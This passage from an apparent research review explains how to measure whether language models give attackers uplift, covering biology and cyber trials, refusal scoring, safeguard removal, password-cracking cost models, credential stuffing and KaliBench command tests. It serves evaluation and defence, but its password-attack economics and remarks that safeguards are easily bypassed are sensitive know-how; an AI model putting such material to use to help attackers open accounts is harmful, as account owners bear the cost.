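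*Blinded grading.* Graders who know which participants had access to the model may score them differently. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, at least four specialists rated each plan without knowing whether its author had access, and another stepped in when their scores differed widely. Facilitators first removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans. A computer can check whether a password opens a test account, but human graders who judge partial progress need the same precautions.

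### Elicitation and refusals

In a human trial, elicitation depends on the participants as well as the evaluator, because a model's knowledge is of little use to someone who asks the wrong questions. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training with language models before assigning them to groups. Those given access could switch freely between models from three companies, and sent an average of 23 prompts a day.

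Novices in the trial got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the models. They did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The trial measured what novices could get out of the models in the summer of 2025, and more practised users might have achieved more.

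Refusals also make uplift harder to measure. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of cyberattack skills in which half of the participants with AI access met refusals. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages. When a participant with AI access fails, the model may have lacked the skill or refused to help.

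Amazon's tests of an earlier model, Nova Premier, show how much the scoring of refusals can affect results. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that the model answered 78 of 120 sensitive biology questions directly and refused or deflected the rest. Specialists gave the direct answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy. If the researchers had scored every refusal and deflection as zero, the average would have been about 5.7, and the model would have looked less knowledgeable than it was.

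An evaluator should therefore count refusals separately and, if possible, run the test both with and without safeguards. The result with safeguards applies to an ordinary user of the product, while the result without them shows what an attacker could gain by getting around them. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people can easily bypass virtually all safeguards or remove them by further training, so some risk limits should ignore them. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommended that some of its tests of Nova Premier's ability to do AI research be repeated without safeguards, because filters had been active the first time.

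### The moving baseline

Uplift also depends on which tools the control group can use. Hong and colleagues blocked language models, which in effect gave their control group the web as it was before chatbots. An attacker today also has AI-assisted search and open models that anyone can download and run.

In a hypothetical study, 5% of novices complete a task with the older web, 25% with today's web and open models, and 30% when they also have a new commercial model. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points compared with the older web and five points compared with today's web and open models. Both figures are correct, but the larger one measures how much language models have changed what novices can do, while the smaller one measures what releasing this model would add.

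Companies do not all use the same baseline. Gupta and colleagues gave their control group a traditional search engine, but they note that Meta's safety framework counts "existing AI" among the resources people already have.

Raman and colleagues see some value in comparing a new model with existing ones but warn against relying on that comparison alone. If a company accepts any model that raises attackers' success rate by less than ten percentage points over the previous model, five releases that add five points each all pass, and together they raise the rate by 25 points. The problem is worse with open models, because a company can withdraw access to its own service but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

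An evaluator can avoid choosing a single baseline by testing three groups: one with the web but no language models, one with the web and freely available models, and one with all of these plus the new model. The first group should get the same materials in every trial so that evaluators can see changes over the years. The main disadvantage is the cost of recruiting a third group.

### What Hong and colleagues found

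The biology trial shows how much the choice of endpoint can affect the conclusion. Its 153 participants worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. To succeed on the main endpoint, they had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, and only nine completed all three tasks.

| Outcome | With language models | Web only | Ratio |
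|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, only those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The group with language models did slightly worse on the main endpoint, but two more successes in that group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The result gives no evidence of uplift, but it is far too imprecise to rule it out.

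Raman and colleagues describe two possible tests for deciding whether a model is safe enough. One requires the average uplift to be below a limit, and the other requires the upper end of its confidence interval to be below that limit. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, Hong and colleagues' result would pass the first test, with a ratio of 0.79, but fail the second, with an upper end of 2.62.

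The researchers then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any improvement. This analysis uses much more of the data than the main endpoint does, but the researchers decided on it after completion rates turned out to be low, so it deserves less weight than an equally precise result from a planned analysis. The two findings are compatible, since 1.42 lies well inside the interval for the main endpoint.

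Participants with language models also got further before they stopped, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are sequential and a group that leads at an early step will tend to lead at the next.

The result for growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Excluding the others can bias the comparison even when the remaining groups are the same size, as they were here. If using a model encouraged some weaker participants to stay, or frustrated some stronger ones into leaving, the remaining groups would differ by more than chance. The main analysis therefore counted everyone and treated dropouts as failures.

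Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for measured results. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Tasks done entirely on a computer can produce very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who have language models with novices who have none, with experts, and with the models working alone. Gupta and colleagues summarise its result as a 4.16-fold increase in novices' accuracy. Testing the models alone shows whether the person contributes anything. Password guessing resembles these tasks in needing no laboratory skills, but answering a set of questions correctly is easier than completing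 a long operation in which any one mistake can make it fail.

### How many participants a trial needs

Researchers can calculate before a trial how many people they need. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

n per group = 7.85 × (p₀ × (1 − p₀) + p₁ × (1 − p₁)) / (p₁ − p₀)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to two common choices: a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the calculation is

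n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² = 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 432

The trial needs about 430 people in each group, or more than 860 in total. The table gives the numbers for other success rates.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 20% | 73 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |

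Halving the difference between the groups' success rates roughly quadruples the number of participants needed, because the sample-size formula squares that difference. Dropouts also increase the number needed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 16% of participants left early or missed too many sessions. If the same share dropped out of a trial that expected success rates of 5% and 10%, and were counted as failures, the rates would fall to 4.2% and 8.4%, and each group would need about 520 people.

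With about 77 people per group and a control rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues had 80% power to detect an increase only if the rate rose to about 22%, more than three times the control rate. They acknowledge that low completion rates limited the power of their planned analyses.

The ten-person pilot used a different rule of thumb, in which the treatment group should be about as large as one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a recent failure. For a very persistent attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which the researchers consider a reasonable starting point for detecting success that occurs about 1% of the time. But if each of 100 participants has a 1% chance of success, the chance that none succeeds is still 37%. Raising the chance of at least one success to 95% would take about 300 people. A single success also would not show that the model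 caused it.

Researchers can gain precision more easily by choosing an endpoint that more people reach, or by scoring how far each person gets. The result describes an easier task than the full attack, so they also need evidence that progress on that task leads to success in the whole operation. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

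### Generative and revisionist uplift

Gupta and colleagues distinguish between help with making a plan from scratch, which they call generative uplift, and help with improving an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift. An attacker who already has a half-working method may benefit from a model in a different way from one who is just starting. The researchers measured both with three groups:

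| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | plans with a search engine | revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | plans with a search engine | does not take part |
| Treatment only | plans with the model | does not take part |

For generative uplift, the researchers compared the treatment group's plans with all the plans people made without the model. For revisionist uplift, they compared the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

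The revisionist uplift measured in the second comparison includes any benefit from the extra time. People given another four hours to work on a plan will probably improve it even without a model, and no group revised its plans using only a search engine. A fourth group that revised without the model would make it possible to separate the benefit of extra time from the model's effect.

The researchers called uplift material if, on at least one measure of plan quality, it was both statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range. They applied this standard to both generative and revisionist uplift. The size requirement keeps trivial differences in a very large study from counting as material. However, a dangerous difference in a small study may fail the significance requirement because there are too few participants. Each group had only 35 to 49 people in each domain, so a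 finding of no material uplift is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Only the radiological domain met the criteria. Amazon, whose unreleased model the study tested, then added safeguards, and the results of a repeat test no longer exceeded the thresholds. All the scores are specialists' opinions of written plans, because nobody can ethically carry out such plans to see whether they work. Evaluators of password guessing can measure success directly by letting participants attack accounts created for the test.

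Gupta and colleagues also compare ten earlier studies, including work by the research organisation RAND and by the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows seven of these studies and Gupta and colleagues' own.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | no significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | at most mild uplift, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
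| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | no significant uplift |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | trend in favour of AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per condition | 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | no significant uplift on the main endpoint |
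| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | material uplift in one of four domains |

The studies use different tasks, scoring and models, so the larger ratios in some later studies do not establish a trend. Anthropic's 2025 ratios come from very small groups, and Gupta and colleagues list no significance test for them.

### Studies of cyberattack skills

The largest controlled trial on computer security described here is by Aguirre and colleagues. RAND ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three practice attacks, each involving a full sequence of steps. A randomly chosen half could use AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

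Hardly anyone completed the more difficult attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The researchers describe the estimates as generally not statistically significant. Small groups would explain this. If half the participants were novices, each novice group had about 39 people. With hypothetical completion rates of 20% and 38%, the 95% margin of error on the 18-point difference would be about 20 points either way. The margin is larger still for the 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain, so the trial offers only weak evidence that novices benefit more.

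Among novices, the uplift was greatest on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding, meaning that the AI gave people the basic skills, or the motivation, to get started and continue. The invented novice who only needed to know what kind of file he had is a similar case.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, though this result was not significant either. Comparing only people who finished can understate AI's benefit, because AI may help some slower people finish, which raises the AI group's average time. Hong and colleagues used a method that also counts people who never finish, and found that participants with language models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

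Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a single novice for almost a year. She was one of the two researchers, a computer science student with six years of experience running computer systems but none in hacking. With an AI agent, she attempted five challenges from the previous year's Austrian national competition, and the researchers compared her results with the survey answers of 29 people who had tried the same challenges. They conclude that the agent made it easier to get started by providing an overview and structure.

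Schachner and Wachter's study cannot measure uplift, because one person's results do not show how much of her performance came from the AI. About half of the comparison group also said they used AI to support individual tasks. The two researchers call their work a case study and declined to run significance tests.

Amazon had experts from its own security teams test Nova Premier by using it to try to develop malicious software and find unknown flaws in existing programs. They concluded that the model met the company's safety requirements, partly because it refused to help or filters blocked the attempts. The report describes no control group and doesn't separate the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards.

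Testers evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite on practice networks in three stages: the agent alone, the agent with additional background information, and a person working with the model. The report describes a marginal improvement in cloud security, "within 10% of human baseline", but does not give the number of participants or their success rates. A small improvement for an expert also does not show what a novice could do with the model, and Amazon's critical threshold concerns a non-expert who gains the ability to find and exploit valuable flaws.

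Trial results can also go out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the RAND trial to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts without real security knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck. A few months earlier, trial participants with AI chatbots and eight hours had almost never completed the harder challenges.

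The new test had no human control group, so strictly speaking it measures capability rather than uplift. But when an agent does nearly all the work, its success rate is close to what a novice could achieve with it. The people without AI in the earlier trial then serve as a rough baseline, and their success rate on the harder challenges was near zero. This suggests that the agent gives anyone able to install it a large uplift over the web alone. It does not show how much uplift the agent gives over other agents already available.

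Two features of the test may make the agents look stronger than they would be in a real attack. The practice systems had no defenders to notice an intrusion and respond. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use changes that another had left behind on a target, which saved it time and money. Evaluators can prevent this by restoring the target before every run.

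## From guessing rates to attacker advantage

A guessing curve shows how many passwords a method finds with a given number of guesses. It leaves out how much computing time each guess takes, how many guesses a login page would accept, and what the attacker could achieve without guessing. A method that clearly outperforms others on the curve can therefore give an attacker very little advantage.

### Producing and checking guesses

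An attacker pays for each guess twice. The guessing program has to produce it, and the attacker then has to check it, by hashing it for comparison with a stolen file or by submitting it to a login page. In an offline trawling attack on N salted accounts, the attacker can produce each guess once and must then hash it N times, once with each salt. For G guesses, the total cost is

cost = F + G × (g + N × h)

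where F is the one-off cost of obtaining and training the program, g is the cost of producing one guess and h is the cost of computing one hash. Each check therefore costs h plus a share of the production cost, g / N, which shrinks as the number of accounts grows.

F can be small. Training *PassGPT+* took 30 hours on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The other terms depend heavily on the hash function. According to *Improving Password Guessing via Representation Learning* (2019), a single graphics processor can compute about 60,000 bcrypt hashes per second without any added work factor, or 1.89 billion SHA-3 hashes per second. FLA, the 2016 neural network, needed more than two weeks to generate 10^10 guesses, or at most about 8,300 per second. The table converts these speeds into microseconds per check.

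| Hash function | FLA's production time, one account | FLA's production time, 10,000 salted accounts | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| bcrypt, no added work factor | 121 | 0.012 | 17 |
| SHA-3 | 121 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |

Against a single bcrypt hash, producing a guess takes about seven times as long as checking it. If the service makes the hash eight times slower, checking a guess takes slightly longer than producing it. Against 10,000 salted accounts, checking a guess with bcrypt takes about 1,400 times as long as producing it, so the speed of the guessing program hardly matters. If those accounts use SHA-3 instead, producing a guess still takes 23 times as long as checking it.

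Services often use slower settings. In an experiment reported in *System Password Security* (2025), bcrypt with a cost setting of 10 limited guessing to about a millionth of the speed possible with MD5. Some very simple passwords that were cracked within seconds under MD5 or SHA-256 took nearly ten hours under bcrypt, although some of the experiment's figures are predictions by the cracking program.

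When checking guesses takes most of the time, two methods that make the same number of guesses take about equally long, so it is fair to compare them at equal numbers of guesses. When producing guesses takes most of the time, the evaluator should give both methods the same amount of time or money. An attacker can store a list of trawling guesses and use it against many stolen files, which spreads the time spent producing the list over more attacks. Targeted guesses must be produced separately for each person, but an online attacker needs few of them. Even at a hypothetical speed of one guess per second, a model needs less than two minutes to produce 100 guesses.

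*Naturally Rehearsing Passwords* (2013) calculates the limit on guesses by dividing the attacker's budget by the price of a guess. If a graphics processor costs a dollar an hour (an invented price), the speeds above give 216 million bcrypt checks per dollar, or 6.8 trillion with SHA-3. An attacker with $1,000 and a million salted bcrypt hashes could then afford about 216,000 guesses per account. A model that overtakes other guessing methods only at 10^8 guesses per account would give this attacker no advantage.

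### What a better or faster guesser is worth

Several fast guessers used together can match a slow one in far less time. *Password Guessers Under a Microscope* (2020) reports that three guessers needing little computation had a combined success rate of 65.5% in under eight hours. A neural network alone reached 64.9%, but it needed a graphics processor and more than two weeks, over 40 times as long. An attacker with a deadline would have chosen the combination. Newer hardware would shorten both attacks, so the ratio between their times matters more than the number of hours.

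How much PassGPT+'s small lead over PassGPT matters depends on how easily an attacker can make more guesses. Going from ten million to 100 million guesses raised PassGPT's match rate from 4.25% to 19.37%, a gain of 15 percentage points. Switching to PassGPT+ at 100 million guesses added only about three points. An attacker who can make ten times as many guesses therefore gains almost five times as much as one who switches to the newer model.

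The three-point lead also amounts to a saving in guesses. PassGPT+ reached PassGPT's final score after between 65 and 83 million guesses, depending on the curve's shape between the two measured points. If PassGPT+ takes more than about 1.2 to 1.5 times as long to produce each guess, PassGPT will do at least as well in the same production time. A slowdown of this size is plausible because PassGPT+ has about 1.4 times as many parameters. PassGPT+ would still keep its lead against a slow hash.

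The same reasoning applies to the smaller version of PassLLM by Zou and colleagues, which generates trawling guesses 11.5 times as fast as the full model. If production takes nearly all the time, an attacker can make up to 11.5 times as many guesses. If production and checking each take half, the whole attack becomes only 1.8 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 11.5) ≈ 1.8

If producing guesses takes 1% of an attack's time, a faster model saves the attacker less than 1% of that time. A faster model is therefore most useful against the services that protect their passwords worst.

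*Leveraging Generative AI for Password Cracking Efficiency Under Resource Constraints* (Wright, 2026), published by the security training organisation SANS, compares AI-assisted password recovery with established methods. It examines whether generative AI can reduce the hardware and money required without lowering the success rate. A commercial chatbot can seem to need no hardware because it runs on its provider's machines, so the evaluator should include its fees in the budget.

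In a targeted attack, researching each victim may be the most time-consuming step. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* predicts that language models will take over this work. If a model cuts the time needed to collect personal details from 20 minutes per person to one, an attacker can pursue 20 times as many people in the same time, even if the success rate per person stays the same. A test that supplies the personal details to every method would miss this advantage.

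### Defences that limit online guessing

NIST limits an account to 100 consecutive failed attempts but recommends that a service disregard earlier failures once the owner logs in successfully, so an attacker can make more than 100 guesses over the account's lifetime. Evaluators should therefore state the period their online budget covers. Not every site follows such rules, and *Pass2Edit* cites research in which only 65% of top sites used protections such as rate limits and lockouts.

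Rate limits restrict online attackers to a small number of guesses, so a model's lead over other methods matters online if it appears within the first hundred guesses, but not if it appears only after a million. The early success of PassLLM and KNNGuess in targeted attacks is therefore more relevant to online accounts than any result at 100 million guesses.

Blocklists, which stop users from choosing common or already leaked passwords, affect the beginning of the curve. NIST recommends a list long enough to cover the passwords that attackers are likely to guess before they reach the attempt limit, and notes that much longer lists add little. A blocklist makes guessing from a standard list of popular passwords less successful, but some users will choose a predictable variation of the refused password. A model that predicts those variations could have a larger advantage on a site with a blocklist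 than on one without. Evaluators need passwords that people chose under a blocklist to test this, because deleting the blocked passwords from an old leak would leave out the replacements.

Length rules also limit where many published results apply. NIST now requires at least 15 characters for a password that is the only login factor. The RockYou tests in *PassGPT+* stop at ten characters and the MAYA tests at 12, so neither contains any password that a service following this rule would accept. NIST permits passwords of eight characters or more if the login also requires a second factor. The published curves cover some of these passwords, but guessing the password correctly is not enough to open the account.

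If an account requires a second factor, the attacker needs something besides the password, such as a six-digit code from the owner's phone. An attacker who makes 100 random guesses at the code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The attacker can instead trick the owner into typing the code into a fake page, then relay it to the real service, so NIST does not regard these codes as resistant to phishing.

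A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that a device or password manager stores. The software ties the key to the real service's web address, so a fake page cannot obtain a usable login from it. Trying common passwords is useless because the owner never chose a secret for the website. The owner may unlock the key with a short PIN, but an attacker would need the device to try PINs, and NIST allows at most ten consecutive failed attempts. If the service still accepts the old password, an attacker can try to guess that instead.

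Defences can reduce a model's absolute uplift without changing its relative uplift. Suppose attackers open 20% of accounts with conventional tools and 25% with the model, and four-fifths of users then add a second factor that the attackers cannot pass. If those users' passwords are as easy to guess as everyone else's, the success rates fall to 4% and 5%. The model still makes attackers 1.25 times as successful, but it now adds one percentage point instead of five. Evaluators who test only password guessing should therefore report what share of accounts can be opened with a password alone.

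### Credential stuffing as a baseline

An attacker who has one of a person's passwords should try it unchanged on the person's other accounts before guessing. This takes only one attempt, which fits within any rate limit, and needs no model. Li and Wang mention two recent large-scale breaches, of 10.8 billion and 26 billion credentials. They also cite estimates that the average user has 80 to 107 online accounts, so one leaked password might work in many places.

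Their results show how much of a targeted attack's success comes from exact reuse. KNNGuess succeeded on 47.10% of common users within 100 guesses when the test included people who had reused the leaked password exactly, and on 25.40% when it excluded them. If r is the share who reused it exactly,

r + (1 − r) × 0.2540 = 0.4710

which gives r ≈ 0.29. Pass2Edit, the strongest earlier method, guessed 23.46% of the passwords that differed from the leaked one. The 47.10% therefore divides roughly as follows:

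| Part of the attack | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Trying the leaked password unchanged | 29.1% |
| Guesses that Pass2Edit would also have supplied | 16.6% |
| Added by KNNGuess | 1.4% |

The split is approximate because the percentages are averages over several attacks. It also treats the two methods' successes as overlapping completely, although each will find some passwords the other misses. Even so, an attacker without any guessing program would already succeed about three-fifths as often as one using KNNGuess.

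Evaluators should report exact reuse separately and then compare methods on the remaining users. They should also say whether the service refuses leaked passwords. If it does, credential stuffing opens fewer accounts, and guessing small changes to leaked passwords accounts for a larger share of the accounts attackers can still open. A language model could then help attackers more than the table shows, but a conventional program that guesses small changes would also help them more.

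### Credentials inside a longer intrusion

In many agent evaluations, a login is one step toward another goal, such as reading a file on a second machine in a practice network. The final score usually does not show how the agent got the password. Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) point out in *KaliBench* that success on such tests depends on planning, interpreting what the system returns, using tools and recovering from errors, so evaluators have trouble attributing a failure to any one of these. They have the same trouble working out which of these led to a success.

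Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of finding a usable password in a forgotten file and, independently, a 40% chance of guessing one. It gets a credential by either route with probability

1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.82

If the other steps succeed together 20% of the time, the agent completes 16.4% of its intrusions. A model that raises the chance of a correct guess from 40% to 50% increases this by only 0.6 percentage points, to 17.0%. If the network contains no forgotten file, the same improvement raises completed intrusions from 8% to 10%. The value of better guessing thus depends on how much administrator carelessness the designers build into the test network.

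Designers can measure the password step by running three versions of the network. The first contains both a password in a file and a guessable account, the second contains only the guessable account, and the third gives the agent the password at the start. The difference in success rates between the second and third versions shows how often the password step holds the agent back. The logs should record every attempted login, the number of guesses, and whether the agent found the successful password, reused it from another machine or guessed it. The number of guesses matters because getting in after 50,000 tries on a practice server without a lockout does not show that the agent could enter a server that follows the NIST limit.

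The choice of the guessable password also affects the result. If the designers take it from the top of a well-known list, any agent that can start a standard password-guessing program will succeed. This may be a useful test of whether the agent can operate the tools, but it doesn't show whether the model predicts passwords better than the list does.

### What KaliBench measures

*KaliBench* tests a narrower skill than an agent test does: whether a model can turn a request in ordinary language into a single command for a security tool. The tools come with Kali Linux, a free operating system. Many of them need a typed command with exact options, and one wrong letter can make it fail. Li and colleagues used a language model to generate requests and matching commands from the tools' documentation, then removed faulty and near-duplicate examples. The test contains 5,000 requests covering 1,642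 tools. A program compares each answer with a reference command and counts it as exactly correct only if the tool and all the options match, apart from recognised alternative spellings.

One of the benchmark's 23 categories covers password tools, but the test involves no password guessing. The researchers ran the reference commands while building the test, but the benchmark does not run the models' commands. A perfect score in the password category would show that a model can write correct commands for existing programs, but not that it can choose a good word list, put guesses in a better order or recognise when further guessing is a waste of time.

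Li and colleagues tested open models in three settings:

| What the model receives | Correct tool | Exactly correct command |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 72.0% | 22.3% |
| The request and 20 possible tool names | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| The request, the names and the tools' documentation | 94.6% | 73.1% |

The documentation made the biggest difference. Since anyone can read the manuals, the 22.3% probably underestimates what an attacker or agent could achieve with a little effort. They could also run a faulty command, read the error message and try again, which a test of single answers does not allow. Even a working command scores zero if it uses a different tool from the reference.

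Three commercial systems took the test without added information. GPT-5.6 Sol got 61.7% of the commands exactly right, OpenAI's coding agent Codex got 51.7% and Claude Opus 5 got 44.0%. Claude Opus 5 answered only 3,675 of the 5,000 requests, which Li and colleagues attribute to safety restrictions. It got 59.9% of its answered requests right, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 61.8%. The gap between their overall scores therefore mostly reflects how many requests each answered, unless the requests Claude Opus 5 left unanswered were unusually hard or easy.

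A model with a high *KaliBench* score might help a novice who gets stuck on the syntax of a standard tool, but only a trial with people can show how often syntax is what stops them. An expert who already knows the command would save only a few minutes. In both cases the conventional tool makes the guesses, so a model can score high even if the method gain is zero.

### What an incident report can establish

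Reports of real attacks can show how intruders use language models, which tests on practice networks cannot. But each report describes only an attack made with a model, so it doesn't show whether the attacker would have succeeded without one.

In a hypothetical case, a security company reports that one person used a chatbot to write scripts that tried factory-set passwords on 5,000 internet-connected devices and got into 600 of them. Every successful password appears in the manufacturers' manuals, so the chatbot did not improve the guesses, and the weak passwords alone explain why the logins worked. The chatbot may still have mattered if the intruder could not program, or if writing the scripts would otherwise have taken weeks. Evidence for this might include the intruder's earlier attacks, failed attempts before the chatbot became available, or conversations in which the chatbot explained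 each step.

An AI company can read the requests an attacker sent to its model, but may not know which other tools the attacker had. The company under attack can count login attempts, but usually cannot tell who or what wrote the script that made them. A report that combines both records supports a stronger conclusion than either alone. Even then, one case cannot give a rate of uplift, because attackers who tried the same method and failed are less likely to be reported.

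Incident reports are most useful to evaluators for choosing realistic tasks. If several reports describe beginners who used a model to organise attacks on default passwords, a trial should test that kind of help. If they describe passwords that standard lists would have missed, evaluators should look for method gain.

### A complete study in outline

The following design brings together the requirements for measuring uplift in password guessing. All the numbers are illustrative.

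The researchers recruit 3,000 adults and tell them that other participants will try to guess their passwords. Each person creates a new password for a test account and promises not to use it anywhere else. They have to log in again a week later, which gives them a reason to choose a password they can remember. The site applies a blocklist and a fixed minimum length. A thousand accounts become targets for an offline task and another thousand for an online task. The attackers receive the remaining thousand passwords as examples of what this population chooses.

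The researchers recruit 72 novices and 72 experienced password-recovery specialists to act as attackers. Within each group, they randomly assign half to work with the model under test. Everyone gets the same training session, conventional guessing programs, word lists, documentation, web access and freely downloadable language models. The comparison therefore measures what the model under test adds to the tools attackers already have. Participants work alone, and the researchers check that nobody in the control group uses that model.

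*Environment and budgets.* The target systems have no connection to outside networks, and participants search the web on separate machines. Each participant works for two days and receives a fresh copy of the targets. In the offline task, the passwords are hashed with salted bcrypt, and each participant may make 10^9 checks, or a million per account if spread evenly. One graphics processor running 60,000 checks per second can do this in about 4.6 hours. In the online task, the login page disables an account after 100 consecutive failures. Each participant also has $50 to spend on producing guesses. Both groups can spend it on rented computing, and the model group can also spend it on the model. A slow or expensive model uses up its users' budget, as it would in a real attack.

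The main result is the share of the thousand offline accounts that each participant opens by the end of the second day. The researchers compare the averages with and without the model, separately for novices and experts. They record the online results, the time to the first opened account and the number of refusals as secondary results. They use logs to identify the program that produced each successful guess. They also run the model as an agent without a human user and compare the guessing methods automatically at equal cost.

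Before the trial, the researchers and the model's developer agree that the model needs further safeguards unless the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its effect is below ten percentage points for novices and five for experts. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points among novices and 7.5 among experts, 36 people per group give margins of error of about seven and 3.5 points. A model with no effect would then pass in each skill group about four times in five. If it failed by chance, the researchers could recruit more people under a rule also written down beforehand.

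For the novices, an average difference of two points would give an interval from about −5 to 9, so the model would pass. A difference of six points would give −1 to 13, and the model would fail because a dangerous amount of uplift would remain possible, even though the interval does not establish any. A difference of 14 points would give 7 to 21, which is good evidence of uplift, although the true effect could still be below ten points.

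The logs and secondary results help to explain what happened:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Novices improve, experts do not, and conventional programs made the successful guesses | The model taught beginners to use existing tools. Slow hashes and blocklists remain as effective as they were against experts. |
| Experts improve, and the model's own guesses opened the extra accounts | The model finds passwords that tuned conventional methods miss. Defenders should add its likely guesses to their blocklists and strength meters. |
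| Both groups improve offline but not online | The blocklist and the attempt limit contained the advantage. The remaining risk depends on thieves obtaining the hashes. |
| The model wins the automatic comparison, but people with it do no better | Its extra guesses duplicate what other tools find, or participants did not use it well. The agent's score helps to decide between these explanations. |
| People with the model do worse | The model gave bad advice, refused to help or cost them time. Frequent refusals would call for a repeat without safeguards. |
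| Nearly everyone opens almost all the accounts, or almost none | The task is too easy or too hard to show a difference. |

This design tests trawling attacks. For a targeted version, the password creators would also have to agree to share personal details or to create passwords for two test sites. The control group would first try exact reuse, then use the best conventional program for guessing small changes to a known password. To measure whether the model reduces the work of researching victims, attackers would have to collect the details themselves from profiles the researchers had prepared, and that time would count toward their budget.

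## Whether stolen passwords may be used in research

The volunteers in the study outlined above know that strangers will attack their passwords. The people in the RockYou file never agreed to anything of the kind, yet researchers have tested guessing methods on their passwords for well over a decade. The usual defence has five premises:

1. The passwords are already public.
2. Attackers use them anyway.
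3. The research protects users.
4. No adequate substitute exists.
5. The research does no further harm.

*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) reviews more than 20 papers based on hacked or leaked data, including five on passwords. In four of the five, the researchers argued that the data were public and that attackers used them too. Only one team argued that it needed the data, although Thomas and colleagues consider this a potentially good justification. Three teams pointed out that earlier studies had used the same leaks. Thomas and colleagues call that a poor argument, because publication does not prove that the earlier work was ethical, and a new study may do something different with the data.

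### The passwords are already public

Anyone can find the RockYou file with a search engine, so no user becomes safer if one laboratory refuses to download it. Kelley and colleagues argued that their use of leaked lists did not increase the harm, because the lists were already easy to find and they made no attempt to connect the passwords with real identities.

People can have a claim to privacy in data that anyone can download. *It's Not Stealing If You Need It*, by Egelman, Bonneau and colleagues, presents a 2012 panel debate on research with stolen data. One panelist, David Dittrich, served on a University of Washington ethics board, which reviews research involving people before it begins. He argued that private data stolen in an intrusion remain private when someone posts them on a public website. On this view, privacy depends on what users could reasonably expect when they gave the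 information, and nobody who types a password into a login form expects researchers to study it. His university defines public data sets as files that someone prepared intending to make them available for public use.

Another panelist, Stuart Schechter, imagined that thieves had posted people's private emails along with their passwords. Researchers could then look for links between embarrassing traits without naming anyone, but the people who wrote the emails might still object. Something similar happened in 2016, when two Danish students published profiles they had copied from the dating site OkCupid, including usernames and sexual preferences. They said the information was already public. *Ethical Conundrums* (Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton et al., 2025) reports that the hosting site removed the data after a legal claim by OkCupid.

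The premise therefore supports only the conclusion that researchers don't make a widely copied list more available by downloading it and keeping it private. Posting a new copy does make the list more available.

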